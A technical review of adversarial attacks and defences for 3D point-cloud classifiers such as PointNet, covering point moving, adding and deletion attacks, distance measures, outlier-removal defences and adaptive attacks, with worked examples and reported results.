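PointNet is a network that classifies point clouds without first turning them into voxels or pictures. A cloud of 1,024 points can list them in any order, and the order should not affect the label. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this by passing each point through the same small network h, which outputs 1,024 features, and keeping only the largest value of each feature:

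u = max over i of h(xᵢ)

These 1,024 maxima don't depend on the order of the points, and further layers turn them into class scores. The full version also has two small networks that first align the data.

Suppose a cloud has four points and h simply returns their coordinates:

| Point | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
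| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A provides the first two maxima and B the third, so A and B are the critical points. Deleting C and D would not change the maxima, nor would adding points whose coordinates stay below them. C and D also have a gradient of zero, and *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) points out that gradient attacks can miss some points for this reason. An attack could still use C, because moving it to x = 1 would make it critical.

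Qi and colleagues proved that PointNet's output stays the same as long as all the critical points remain and no added point exceeds any of the maxima. Their experiments also suggested that the network was robust. Deleting half the points lowered its accuracy on ModelNet40 by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points, while VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. A PointNet trained on data with outliers was still more than 80% accurate when a fifth of the points were randomly scattered outliers.

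These results hardly apply to an attacker, who can move or delete the critical points that the proof assumes will stay. In the four-point example, deleting a random point has an even chance of changing nothing, but an attacker would delete B, which lowers the third maximum from 0.7 to 0.3. On a real surface, a neighbouring point often has nearly the same feature value, so losing one point barely changes the maximum. This helps when points disappear at random, but an attacker can target the neighbours as well.

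Moving points at random is also a weak test, because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do in images. In a linear model with 3,072 coordinates and weights of similar size, the worst change has about 55 times the typical effect of a random one (√3,072 ≈ 55). PointNet was trained with small random movements of the points, but training with random changes had barely protected image networks from FGSM. Xiang and colleagues, who included PointNet's lead researcher, noted that the original experiments had not tested deliberate manipulation, and their own attacks on PointNet succeeded.

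Taking the maximum weakens the argument from high dimension, because only critical points have a gradient. If 300 points were critical, an attacker could use 900 coordinates instead of 3,072, which is still more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. There is provably at most one critical point per feature, but this limit has no effect when a network has 1,024 features and the cloud has 1,024 points.

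### What did not carry over

An attack on an image changes the colours of pixels that stay in place, whereas an attack on a point cloud has to move, add or remove points. The value in row 5, column 9 of an image always describes the same place, but the 59th point in a cloud could be anywhere on the object.

The ℓp norms compare two inputs entry by entry, so the result depends on the order in which each point cloud lists its points. Suppose two clouds each consist of the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) but list them in opposite orders. They describe the same shape, yet the ℓ2 distance between the lists is √2. The norms therefore make sense only if the attacker keeps track of which new point corresponds to which original. Naderi and Bajić note that this is possible when an attack only shifts points, but not when it adds or drops them.

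Coordinates also have no fixed range, so an attack can move a point any distance, whereas even the one-pixel attack has to stay within the colour scale. The meaning of a budget therefore depends on how the data is scaled. A budget of ε = 0.05 is a fortieth of the diameter of a point cloud scaled to radius 1, but only 5 centimetres on a car measured in metres. Researchers also cannot compare budgets between different kinds of 3D data. Su, Gadelha and colleagues warned against comparing their ε for PointNet with their ε for VoxNet, because the first limits how far a point moves and the second limits how much the fullness of a cube changes.

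FGSM still works on coordinates, but it lets each point move in only eight directions. It changes x, y and z by ε each, up or down, so the point lands on a corner of a cube centered on its original position, ε√3 away. These directions are arbitrary because they depend on how the object is turned. Liu, Yu and Su therefore mainly used gradient steps that can point in any direction.

An image has a fixed number of pixels, but an attacker can add points to a cloud, and each new point could go anywhere in space. The gradient shows how to improve a point's position only after the attacker has placed it, so the attacker must first choose a good starting position.

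### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

To compare clouds of different sizes, researchers measure how far each point is from the nearest point in the other cloud. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, and the Chamfer distance is based on their average. For an original cloud S and an altered cloud S′, let d(p, Q) be the distance from point p to the nearest point in cloud Q. Then:

Hausdorff = max( largest d(s′, S), largest d(s, S′) )

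Chamfer = average d(s′, S) + average d(s, S′)

where s runs over the points of S and s′ over those of S′. *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) gives both formulas in this form.

Suppose S contains (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and an attacker deletes the last point and adds (1, 0.5, 0). The nearest-point distances are 0, 0 and 0.5 from the altered cloud to the original, and 0, 0 and 1 from the original to the altered cloud. The Hausdorff distance is 1, and the Chamfer distance is 0.5/3 + 1/3 = 0.5.

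Other papers square the distances, add them up without averaging, or measure in one direction only. The same two clouds then get quite different values:

| Version | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions, plain distances | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both directions, squared distances | 1 | 0.417 |
| Both directions, squared distances, summed | not applicable | 1.25 |
| Altered cloud to original only, squared distances | 0.25 | 0.083 |

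*A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (2016) made the Chamfer distance popular for point clouds and describes it as a sum of squared distances, while *3D Shape Generation* (2025) averages them. Xiang and colleagues use the version in the last row because their point-adding attacks leave the original points in place. That version cannot detect deletion, since every remaining point is still at distance zero from the original cloud. Naderi and Bajić's formula for the Hausdorff distance runs in the opposite direction from their description, probably by mistake, and gives zero for any attack that only adds points.

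The choice of measure affects which changes count as small. If one of 1,024 points ends up 0.5 away from the nearest original point, the Hausdorff distance is at least 0.5, but the last row's version of the Chamfer distance is only 0.25/1,024, or about 0.00024, the same as if every point were about 0.016 away. *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* rejects the Hausdorff distance for training networks because a few outliers can determine its value. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may prefer the Hausdorff distance because of this sensitivity, since a single stray point is easy to see and filter out.

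## The first attacks on point clouds (2018–2019)

The first attacks on point-cloud classifiers adapted attacks on images. In September 2018, Xiang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner loss to move an object's points or add new ones. In January 2019, Liu, Yu and Su applied FGSM, the basic iterative method and JSMA to point clouds. Both groups mainly targeted PointNet, and their strongest attacks fooled it at least 90% of the time. But the altered clouds often failed to fool other networks, and filters that delete stray points stopped many of the attacks until attackers accounted for them.

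### Moving existing points

Xiang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make PointNet assign an object to a target class t:

minimise f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's penalty with κ = 0, which falls to zero once the target class's score reaches that of the best competing class. The weight λ multiplies the distance D, whereas Carlini and Wagner's c multiplied the penalty. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller change that is less likely to succeed. Xiang and colleagues searched for a suitable λ in ten steps and kept the smallest successful change.

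For attacks that only move points, D was the ℓ2 length of all the movements together. Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40 and tried to make the classifier mistake each object for each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The ℓ2 length averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. If all 1,024 points moved equally far, a length of 0.30 would mean that each moved about 0.0095, or slightly less than 1% of the radius of the sphere around the object.

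### Adding points, clusters and small objects

At most starting positions, an added point gives the attacker no gradient. In the four-point example of the previous section, A has the largest x-coordinate, 0.9, and C has 0.5. A copy of C does not affect the maximum of x until it moves past 0.9, so its gradient for that feature is zero until then. A copy of A raises the maximum as soon as it moves outwards, but moving it inwards has no effect because A is still there. In this simple version of PointNet, added points can therefore raise the maxima but never lower them.

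Xiang and colleagues therefore started each new point as a copy of a critical point, then moved the copies to minimise the same objective and discarded any that hardly moved. They measured D with either the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance, and both versions reached the target class every time. The Hausdorff version added 88 points on average and the Chamfer version 51. The Chamfer version left more obvious stray points, since an average can stay low despite a few large distances.

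The starting positions seem to matter a lot. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, placed new points at random before following the gradient. Adding 100 points lowered PointNet's accuracy only from 89.2% to 80.3%, or to 75.1% with a Chamfer budget four times as large. The two attacks also used different losses and searches, so the starting positions may not explain the whole gap.

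Scattered extra points look like noise, so Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact shapes. To decide where to put them, they looked for places where the critical points of eight objects from the target class bunched together. For the target "airplane", this might be where a wing tip would be. They put a cluster of 32 points in each of the largest bunches, then adjusted the points to fool the network while keeping each cluster narrow and close to the object. In another version, the added shapes were miniature airplanes of 64 points each, and the attack penalised changes to their shape.

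| Shapes added | Success with clusters | Width of a cluster | Success with miniature airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.54 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.31 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 97.3% |

A single cluster had to be more than a quarter as wide as the sphere around the object, so it was conspicuous. Xiang and colleagues report in their abstract that all targeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but attacks using one or two clusters, or the airplanes, did not exceed that rate. They compared the airplanes to small drones hovering near an object, and acknowledged that they did not know how an attacker could add scattered points in the real world.

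### Three versions of FGSM

Liu, Yu and Su computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each point's coordinates and tried three ways to turn it into a step of limited size. The three methods differ in what the limit ε applies to. Suppose one point has the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- Per coordinate: this is ordinary FGSM, which moves each coordinate by ε according to its sign. With ε = 0.05, the step is (0.05, −0.05, 0).
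- Per point: the attacker scales the point's gradient to length ε. Its length is 0.5, so with ε = 0.05 the step is (0.03, −0.04, 0).
- Whole cloud: the attacker scales the gradient of all the points together to length ε. If that gradient has length 5 and ε is 1, the step is (0.06, −0.08, 0).

The per-coordinate step moves the point by 0.071 in a slightly different direction from the gradient, while the per-point step moves it by exactly 0.05 in the gradient's direction. In the whole-cloud version, a point with a tenth of this gradient would move a tenth as far, so a few sensitive points may move a long way and become outliers. The three versions had similar success rates when repeated over several steps. Liu, Yu and Su mainly tested the per-point and whole-cloud versions.

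They also adapted JSMA. The 3D version finds the point whose movement most lowers the output for the correct class while raising the others, and shifts it by 0.5 along each axis. This moves the point a total distance of 0.87, which is large for an object of radius 1. The attack repeats this step ten times, so it moves at most ten points.

The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks on ModelNet40 objects that the network had classified correctly. The budgets were 1 for the whole cloud and 0.05 per point, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. PointNet++ is a successor to PointNet that first processes small groups of neighbouring points.

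| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| One step, whole cloud | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Iterative, whole cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| One step, per point | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Iterative, per point | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Iterative, whole cloud, short movements only | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Iterative, whole cloud, along the surface only | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| JSMA | 56.4% | 9.8% |

Repeating the step raised the success rate considerably, as it had for images. On a smaller set of 16 classes, the iterative whole-cloud attack also made smaller changes than the one-step attack, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.6 instead of 1.0. PointNet++ was more vulnerable than PointNet to the iterative attacks but much less vulnerable to JSMA. Liu, Yu and Su thought it resisted JSMA better because it groups nearby points and can ignore one that has moved far away.

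"Short movements" in the table means that no point moved further than the average distance between neighbouring points. In the surface version, points could only slide along the original surface, so the shape stayed the same and only the density of the points changed. This version still sometimes worked, which indicates that PointNet's answer depends partly on how a scanner samples an object. Larger budgets raised its success rate to between 30% and 40%, where it levelled off.

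The per-point attack also suggests that many of PointNet's input points have no gradient, so gradient attacks can't move them. If all 1,024 points had moved by 0.05, the total ℓ2 length would have been 1.6, but the average across the 16 classes was 1.2, which corresponds to about 576 moving points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed a similar iterative attack with a limit on the Chamfer distance. PointNet's accuracy fell to 59.2% at a distance of 0.02, 9.3% at 0.05 and zero at 0.06.

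Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Defense-PointNet* that a PointNet trained on 16 classes of another dataset, ShapeNet, was still 86.57% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.1 and 64.78% at ε = 0.2. These results seem to show that PointNet resists FGSM quite well, but the paper's formula for the attack leaves out the sign and adds ε times the raw gradient. A true sign step with ε = 0.1 can move a point by up to 0.17, far more than the per-point attack of Liu, Yu and Su. If the experiments used the paper's formula instead, many points may hardly have moved, and the two values of ε are not comparable with those in other studies.

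The defence in the same paper trains PointNet on these examples alongside a second network that classifies objects as clean or attacked. The resulting model was 94.08% accurate on clean objects and 96.35% accurate on attacked ones, compared with 93.04% and 94.92% for ordinary adversarial training. Higher accuracy on attacked objects than on clean ones is a possible sign of label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues had found on ImageNet. Zhang, Liang and colleagues did not test the defence against iterative attacks, which might have shown whether labels were leaking.

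### Which classes the attacks aimed at

Liu, Yu and Su also ran targeted attacks on every pair of 16 classes, hand-picked for their distinct shapes. The attacks succeeded 79.6% of the time, and PointNet's average confidence in the target class was 97.0%. They needed a larger budget of 5 for the whole cloud, or an average movement of about 0.16 per point. Xiang and colleagues' optimised attack had needed about a sixteenth as much movement to succeed every time, although on different classes.

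Both groups covered all pairs of their chosen classes, so they didn't need to single out the least likely class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues mentioned the iterative least-likely-class method, FGSM and the one-pixel attack as background, but ran only untargeted attacks. According to Naderi and Bajić, attackers of point clouds usually target either the most likely wrong class or a random one.

Su, Gadelha and colleagues used a form of the least-likely-class method on 3D data in their 2018 study of voxel models. They targeted the classes that two voxel models had scored lowest, and their steps followed the gradient of the target's score instead of the signs of a loss gradient.

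Su, Gadelha and colleagues then reused the same 400 combinations of object and target on PointNet, so the targets were the least likely classes for the voxel models but not necessarily for PointNet. The attack succeeded in 379 of the 400 cases, with an average ε of 0.045. They concluded from the sizes of ε that PointNet was more robust than the voxel models, despite warning that these values are not comparable. By the attack's success rate, PointNet did slightly worse than VoxNet, which the attack fooled in 370 cases.

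### Transfer between point-cloud networks

Xiang and colleagues tested their altered clouds on four other networks. One was PointNet++, and another was DGCNN, which repeatedly regroups points by the similarity of their features. The other two were PointNets, one trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training objects) and one trained from different random starting weights. Almost none of the clouds produced the target class on these networks, so any wrong answer counts as a success in the table.

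| Network tested | Moved points | Three clusters | Three miniature airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| DGCNN | 1.9% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| PointNet, data augmentation | 3.0% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PointNet, different random start | 5.5% | 48.3% | 39.2% |

Xiang and colleagues suggested that special properties of 3D models might explain the low transfer rates and help defenders. The attack's design also explains the low rates, because it looks for the smallest change and stops when the target class's score equals the highest of the others. The altered cloud therefore lies at the decision boundary of one network. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations of handwritten digits had transferred just as poorly to a network trained on other images. Adding clusters made larger changes, which transferred better, especially to the other two PointNets.

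Liu, Yu and Su's gradient attacks, which use a fixed budget, transferred more often. Of the one-step examples that fooled PointNet, 30.6% also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of the iterative examples. From PointNet++ to PointNet, the rates were 29.3% and 10.0%. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that one-step attacks transferred more often than iterative ones on ImageNet, and Liu, Yu and Su accepted their explanation that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are made for.

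Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked whether poor transfer between models was a property of point clouds or of the attack. Their ordinary iterative examples, made for PointNet, lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ only from 94.63% to 94.21%. They then added momentum, as other researchers had done for images, but moved the points along the running total of gradients instead of using only its signs. With the same limit of 0.03 on Chamfer distance, the new examples made for PointNet cut the accuracy of PointNet++ from 80.30% to 5.46% and that of DGCNN from 90.07% to 4.80%.

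This is a far larger improvement than momentum brings for images, where it raised one transfer rate from 36.5% to 57.9%. Part of it may come from longer steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues usually gave the earlier gradients full weight (μ = 1), so when successive gradients agree, the running total grows and each step is longer than the last. That could carry the clouds well past the boundary. The accuracies before the attack also differ (94.63% and 80.30% for the same network), so the two tests seem to have used different sets of objects. Even so, the drop in accuracy to about 5% shows that point-cloud networks are not generally immune to transferred attacks.

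### PointNet as a defence for handwritten digits

Xiang and colleagues also suggested using PointNet to protect image classifiers. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, with FGSM on MNIST digits. They then turned each altered digit into pure black and white, gave the resulting image to LeNet, and sampled 256 points from it for PointNet to classify.

| ε | LeNet, original images | LeNet, black and white | PointNet |
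|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

At ε = 0.4, PointNet was 82 percentage points more accurate than LeNet on the original images, but 63 of those points came from converting the images to black and white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. If the cut-off is 0.5, a change of 0.4 leaves these pixels on the same side of it, so the conversion removes most of the perturbation. This also explains why accuracy fell sharply at ε = 0.5.

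PointNet still did better than LeNet on the black-and-white images, but the attacker had made the examples for LeNet, so the result measures how well they transfer to PointNet, not how well PointNet resists a direct attack. Zhang, Yang and colleagues later ran both tests on a PointNet that treated each pixel as a point whose height was its grey level. It was 98.9% accurate on examples that fooled a LeNet-like network every time, but only 21% accurate when they attacked it directly. Examples made for PointNet lowered the LeNet-like network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%, although they looked less natural than ordinary digits.

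### Deleting stray points

Outlier removal is an older method for cleaning 3D scans. For each point i, the defender computes dᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

dᵢ ≥ d̄ + α · σ

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud.

Suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, with k = 2 and α = 1.1. Their average distances are 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 4.5. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the limit is 3.125 and the filter deletes only the point at 8. An attacker could instead put three points at 8, 8.1 and 8.2. Each now has two near neighbours, and the limit falls to about 1.41. The filter then keeps all three and deletes the genuine points at 0 and 4.

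Liu, Yu and Su used k = 10 and α = 1 and compared this filter with two other defences. One was adversarial training with one-step examples, and the other deleted the 100 points with the largest gradients. These are the error rates of PointNet on the 16 hand-picked classes:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Deleting 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
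| Iterative, whole cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Iterative, per point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Iterative, short movements only | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| JSMA | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

They concluded that point-cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers, for three reasons. Clean points lie close to their neighbours, a defender can delete suspicious points without spoiling the shape, and PointNet's max pooling hides many points from gradient attacks. Once the defender has deleted the altered points, the hidden ones can represent the object instead.

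The reasons are plausible, but the experiment does not establish the comparison with images. Liu, Yu and Su did not test an image classifier alongside PointNet or describe an attack that took the filter into account. Image attacks also look fragile when the attacker has not prepared for a defense. Kurakin and colleagues had found that blur, noise or JPEG compression could then undo up to 80–90% of iterative attacks.

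*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) built a fuller defence around outlier removal. It first filters the cloud with k = 2 and α = 1.1. A second network then fills in points to make a denser, smoother cloud of 2,048 points, which PointNet classifies. The table shows PointNet's accuracy against Xiang and colleagues' attacks, with random deletion of 500 points for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Random deletion | DUP-Net |
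|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% |
| Moved points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 12.7% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Added points, Chamfer | 11.8% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Three clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| Three miniature airplanes | 2.7% | 92.4% | 68.4% |

Nearly all of the protection against moved points came from the filter, which reached 81.4% without the second network. But deleting points at random already achieved 64.7%, so much of the benefit came from disturbing a delicately balanced attack and not from recognising the altered points. Random deletion even did better than DUP-Net against clusters and airplanes. (The accuracies of 92% are higher than the 83% on clean objects, so these tests probably used a different selection of objects.)

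DUP-Net could also lower accuracy. DGCNN correctly classified 91.2% of clouds in which an attacker had moved points to fool PointNet, but only 40.7% when DUP-Net processed them first. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommended DUP-Net only against white-box attacks, although they assumed that the attacker would compute the attack on PointNet without knowing about the filter. They argued that the filter would be difficult to bypass because it has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated several image defences that relied on the same argument.

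### Attacking through the filter

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, found a simple way around the missing gradient. At each step of the attack, they ran the filter and noted which points it kept. They treated that selection as fixed and computed the gradient for the surviving points through the rest of DUP-Net. The selection can change at the next step, so the result is only an approximation, but it was good enough:

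| Carlini–Wagner attack computed on | Accuracy of DUP-Net | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet alone | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the point-filling network | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| All of DUP-Net, including the filter | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The filter forced the attacker to make a change about twice as large, but Sun and colleagues judged the results almost indistinguishable by eye from those of the attack that ignored the filter. They also found that ordinary PGD, which does not account for the filter, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% while moving every coordinate by at most 0.01. The point-filling network turned out to be sensitive to such small movements, which also leave few outliers for the filter to delete. DUP-Net had looked strong in the original tests partly because they used attacks that move some points a long way.

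The Joint Gradient Based Attack (JGBA) of Ma, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense for 3D Point Cloud*, is designed to work with or without outlier removal. Naderi and Bajić give its objective as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · L(θ, S(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

S is the outlier filter. The first term rewards changes that fool the network without filtering, and the second rewards changes that still fool it after filtering. If the attack moves a point so far that the filter deletes it, that point contributes nothing to the second term, so the attack has to rely on points the filter keeps.

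Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed detecting attacks instead of removing them. Their detector changes a cloud slightly many times and measures how much PointNet's output varies, because attacked clouds tend to give less stable answers. It caught 80.8% of their gradient attacks with a Chamfer distance of 0.02 while raising false alarms on 10% of correctly classified clean objects. They also tried to evade the detector with an attack that averaged its gradient over 100 changed copies. This attack seldom fooled PointNet, which stayed 64–88% accurate, compared with 9.3% under the ordinary attack at the same budget. Detection mostly improved, which they took as evidence of robustness, but results from such a weak attack are poor evidence of whether a competent attacker could both fool PointNet and evade the detector.

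Naderi and Bajić suggest, contrary to Liu, Yu and Su, that attacks on point clouds may be harder to defend against than attacks on images, because people are less used to looking at point clouds and may not notice the changes. Neither view is based on a direct comparison. Evidence from DUP-Net indicates that filtering makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

The early attacks and filters are still used as benchmarks. Ji (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, criticised researchers for often testing new defences against only a few early attacks. The defences in Jung's *APC* (2026) include removing outliers and randomly deleting 500 points, and the attacks include moving points, adding points and adding clusters.

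## Attacks that remove or move only a few points (2018–2026)

An attacker can fool a point-cloud classifier by deleting some of an object's points or by moving only a few of them. Deletion has no counterpart in images, where an attacker can turn a pixel black but cannot remove it from the grid. The one-pixel attack has a 3D counterpart, the one-point attack, which moves a single point and is much more effective, fooling PointNet on 98.7% of objects. However, the moved point usually ends up so far from the object that a simple filter finds it.

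### Deleting the most important points

A point is either in the cloud or not, so the loss has no gradient with respect to deleting it. An attacker could delete each point in turn and measure how much the loss rises, but there are too many combinations of points to test them all. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect from a single gradient by treating deletion as a move to the centre of the cloud, where a point gives almost no information about the object's shape. To check this, they made two versions of thousands of clouds, one with 100 of the 1,024 points deleted and one with the same points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time.

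Each point gets this score:

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r²

Here r is the point's distance from the centre, and ∂L/∂r is the rate at which the loss changes as the point moves outwards. Suppose a point lies at (0.6, 0.8, 0), so r = 1, and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.3, −0.4, 0). The outward slope is 0.6 · (−0.3) + 0.8 · (−0.4) = −0.5, so moving the point inwards raises the loss, and the score is 0.5. A point half as far out with the same slope scores 0.125. A linear estimate would multiply the slope by r, so using r² gives extra weight to outer points.

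When a point is deleted, a neighbour may become critical in its place, so Zheng and colleagues deleted five points at a time and recomputed the scores after each round. Deleting 200 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, while deleting 200 at random left it at 87.7%. Deleting the points that supplied the most maxima in PointNet's pooling layer cut accuracy to 58.1%, so the gradient contains information that is missing from a count of maxima.

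Later researchers adopted the attack as a standard test under the names Drop100 and Drop200, after the number of points deleted. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, measured these accuracies, including for PointConv, a network that applies filters to neighbouring points:

| Network | No attack | Drop100 | Drop200 | Drop200, then outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.4% | 64.7% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
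| PointNet++ | 89.3% | 80.2% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| DGCNN | 91.5% | 75.2% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| PointConv | 88.5% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 63.8% |

Outlier removal provides little defense against point deletion because deletion leaves no stray points to remove, and a filter cannot restore the missing ones. But deletion is a weaker attack than moving points, which reduced all four networks to 0% accuracy in the same tests.

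PointNet is consistently the most vulnerable network. Ji also found this in 2023, when a deletion attack left PointNet with 59.6% accuracy and DGCNN with 73.1%. The ranking of the other networks is less certain. Zheng and colleagues found DGCNN more robust than PointNet++ (64.2% against 58.5% after 200 deletions) and suggested that DGCNN relies more on the whole cloud, but Wu and colleagues found PointNet++ more robust.

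Some of the accuracy loss may occur because the deletions change the shape too much. The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people also mistook several of the remaining shapes for other objects. These point clouds are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person would no longer give them the original label.

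Deleting the lowest-scoring points instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. This can't be used to clean up scans of new objects before classifying them, because the score depends on the loss for the correct label, which is not yet known.

It is unclear how well deletion attacks transfer to other networks. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that Drop100 clouds made for PointNet had a success rate of 40.0% on PointNet and 15.6–17.9% on three other networks. Such networks misclassify about a tenth of unaltered objects, so if the reported rates include those errors, the transferred attack added few new ones.

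### Removing critical points

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) looked for the smallest set of points whose removal changes the label. Their algorithm finds the critical points, ranks them, and deletes them in order, skipping any whose removal would raise the network's confidence in the correct class. It then finds the new critical points and repeats. Once the label changes, it puts back every point whose removal wasn't necessary.

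They proved that this procedure finds the smallest possible set if it tries every order of deletion. A PointNet cloud of 2,048 points had about 450 to 500 critical points, which is too many to try every order in practice. They stopped the search after two to five seconds per object, so smaller sets than the ones they found may also work. The table gives accuracy on 200 test objects. The street scans are cars, trucks and other objects that a self-driving car recorded with lidar.

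| Network and data | Removal | None removed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Chosen | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| PointNet, street scans | Random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| PointNet, street scans | Chosen | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | Random | 76.1% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 12.3% |
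| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | Chosen | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing only 6.5% of the occupied cubes reduced VoxNet's accuracy to zero. PointNet tolerated more removal on average, but it misclassified some objects after very few points were removed. In one case, removing 32 of 2,048 points made it classify a man in a winter coat as a "plant".

The attack also works when the attacker cannot see inside PointNet. The attacker deletes one point at a time and finds the critical points by checking whether the output changes. On the street scans, this black-box version gave the same accuracies but took 24 seconds per object instead of five.

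### Moving as few points as possible

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, kept every point but moved as few as they could. Each point pᵢ becomes pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is a movement and aᵢ is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays. The attack solves:

minimise λ₁‖a‖₀ + λ₂D(P, P′) + h(P′)

The first term counts the moved points, and D measures the distance between the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′. The penalty h is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero once the network misclassifies the cloud.

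The count has no useful gradient, so the attack lets each aᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and uses their sum instead. It starts each aᵢ at random near 0 or near 1, then takes 250 gradient steps. Any point whose aᵢ ends at 0 stays in place.

| Network | Success, ModelNet40 | Points moved | Success, real indoor scans | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 | 91.7% | 34 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 | 94.1% | 50 |
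| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 | 66.5% | 103 |

For PointNet, 36 points are about 4% of the cloud. Although the search started from random choices, roughly half of the points the attack chose were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or very close to a critical point. The changes were small, with an average Hausdorff distance of 0.019 on ModelNet40.

Kim and colleagues also compared their attack with the selection rules from the two deletion studies, but they moved the selected points instead of deleting them. The success rates were 58.4% when they selected points with high saliency scores and 19.0% when they selected critical points, so these figures do not measure how well deletion works.

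### The one-point attack

Tan and Kotthaus reduced the number of moved points to one in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*. The attack first has to pick the right point, and using the ordinary gradient to do this can fail. Suppose the score for "car" rises by 2 per unit as a point moves away from the centre, but levels off at 1 once the point is 0.5 away. At 0.9, the point's gradient is zero, although the point is responsible for the whole score.

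Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's answers, avoids this problem. It moves the input in a straight line from a neutral starting value to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first 0.5 of the path and zero for the remaining 0.4, so the average is about 1.11. Multiplying this by the distance of 0.9 gives the point an attribution of 1, the full score.

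The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the attribution of every point and select the highest.
2. Set the gradient of all the other points to zero, so that only the selected point can move.
3. Move it with Adam, a standard optimiser, to lower the score of the class the network currently predicts.
4. Compare the average score over each 25 steps with the previous 25. If it has risen, shift the point by a small random amount.
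5. Stop when the label changes, or give up when the attack stops making progress.

Choosing the point by the ordinary gradient lowered the success rate on PointNet from 98.7% to 82.5%, and leaving out the random shifts lowered it to 56.1%.

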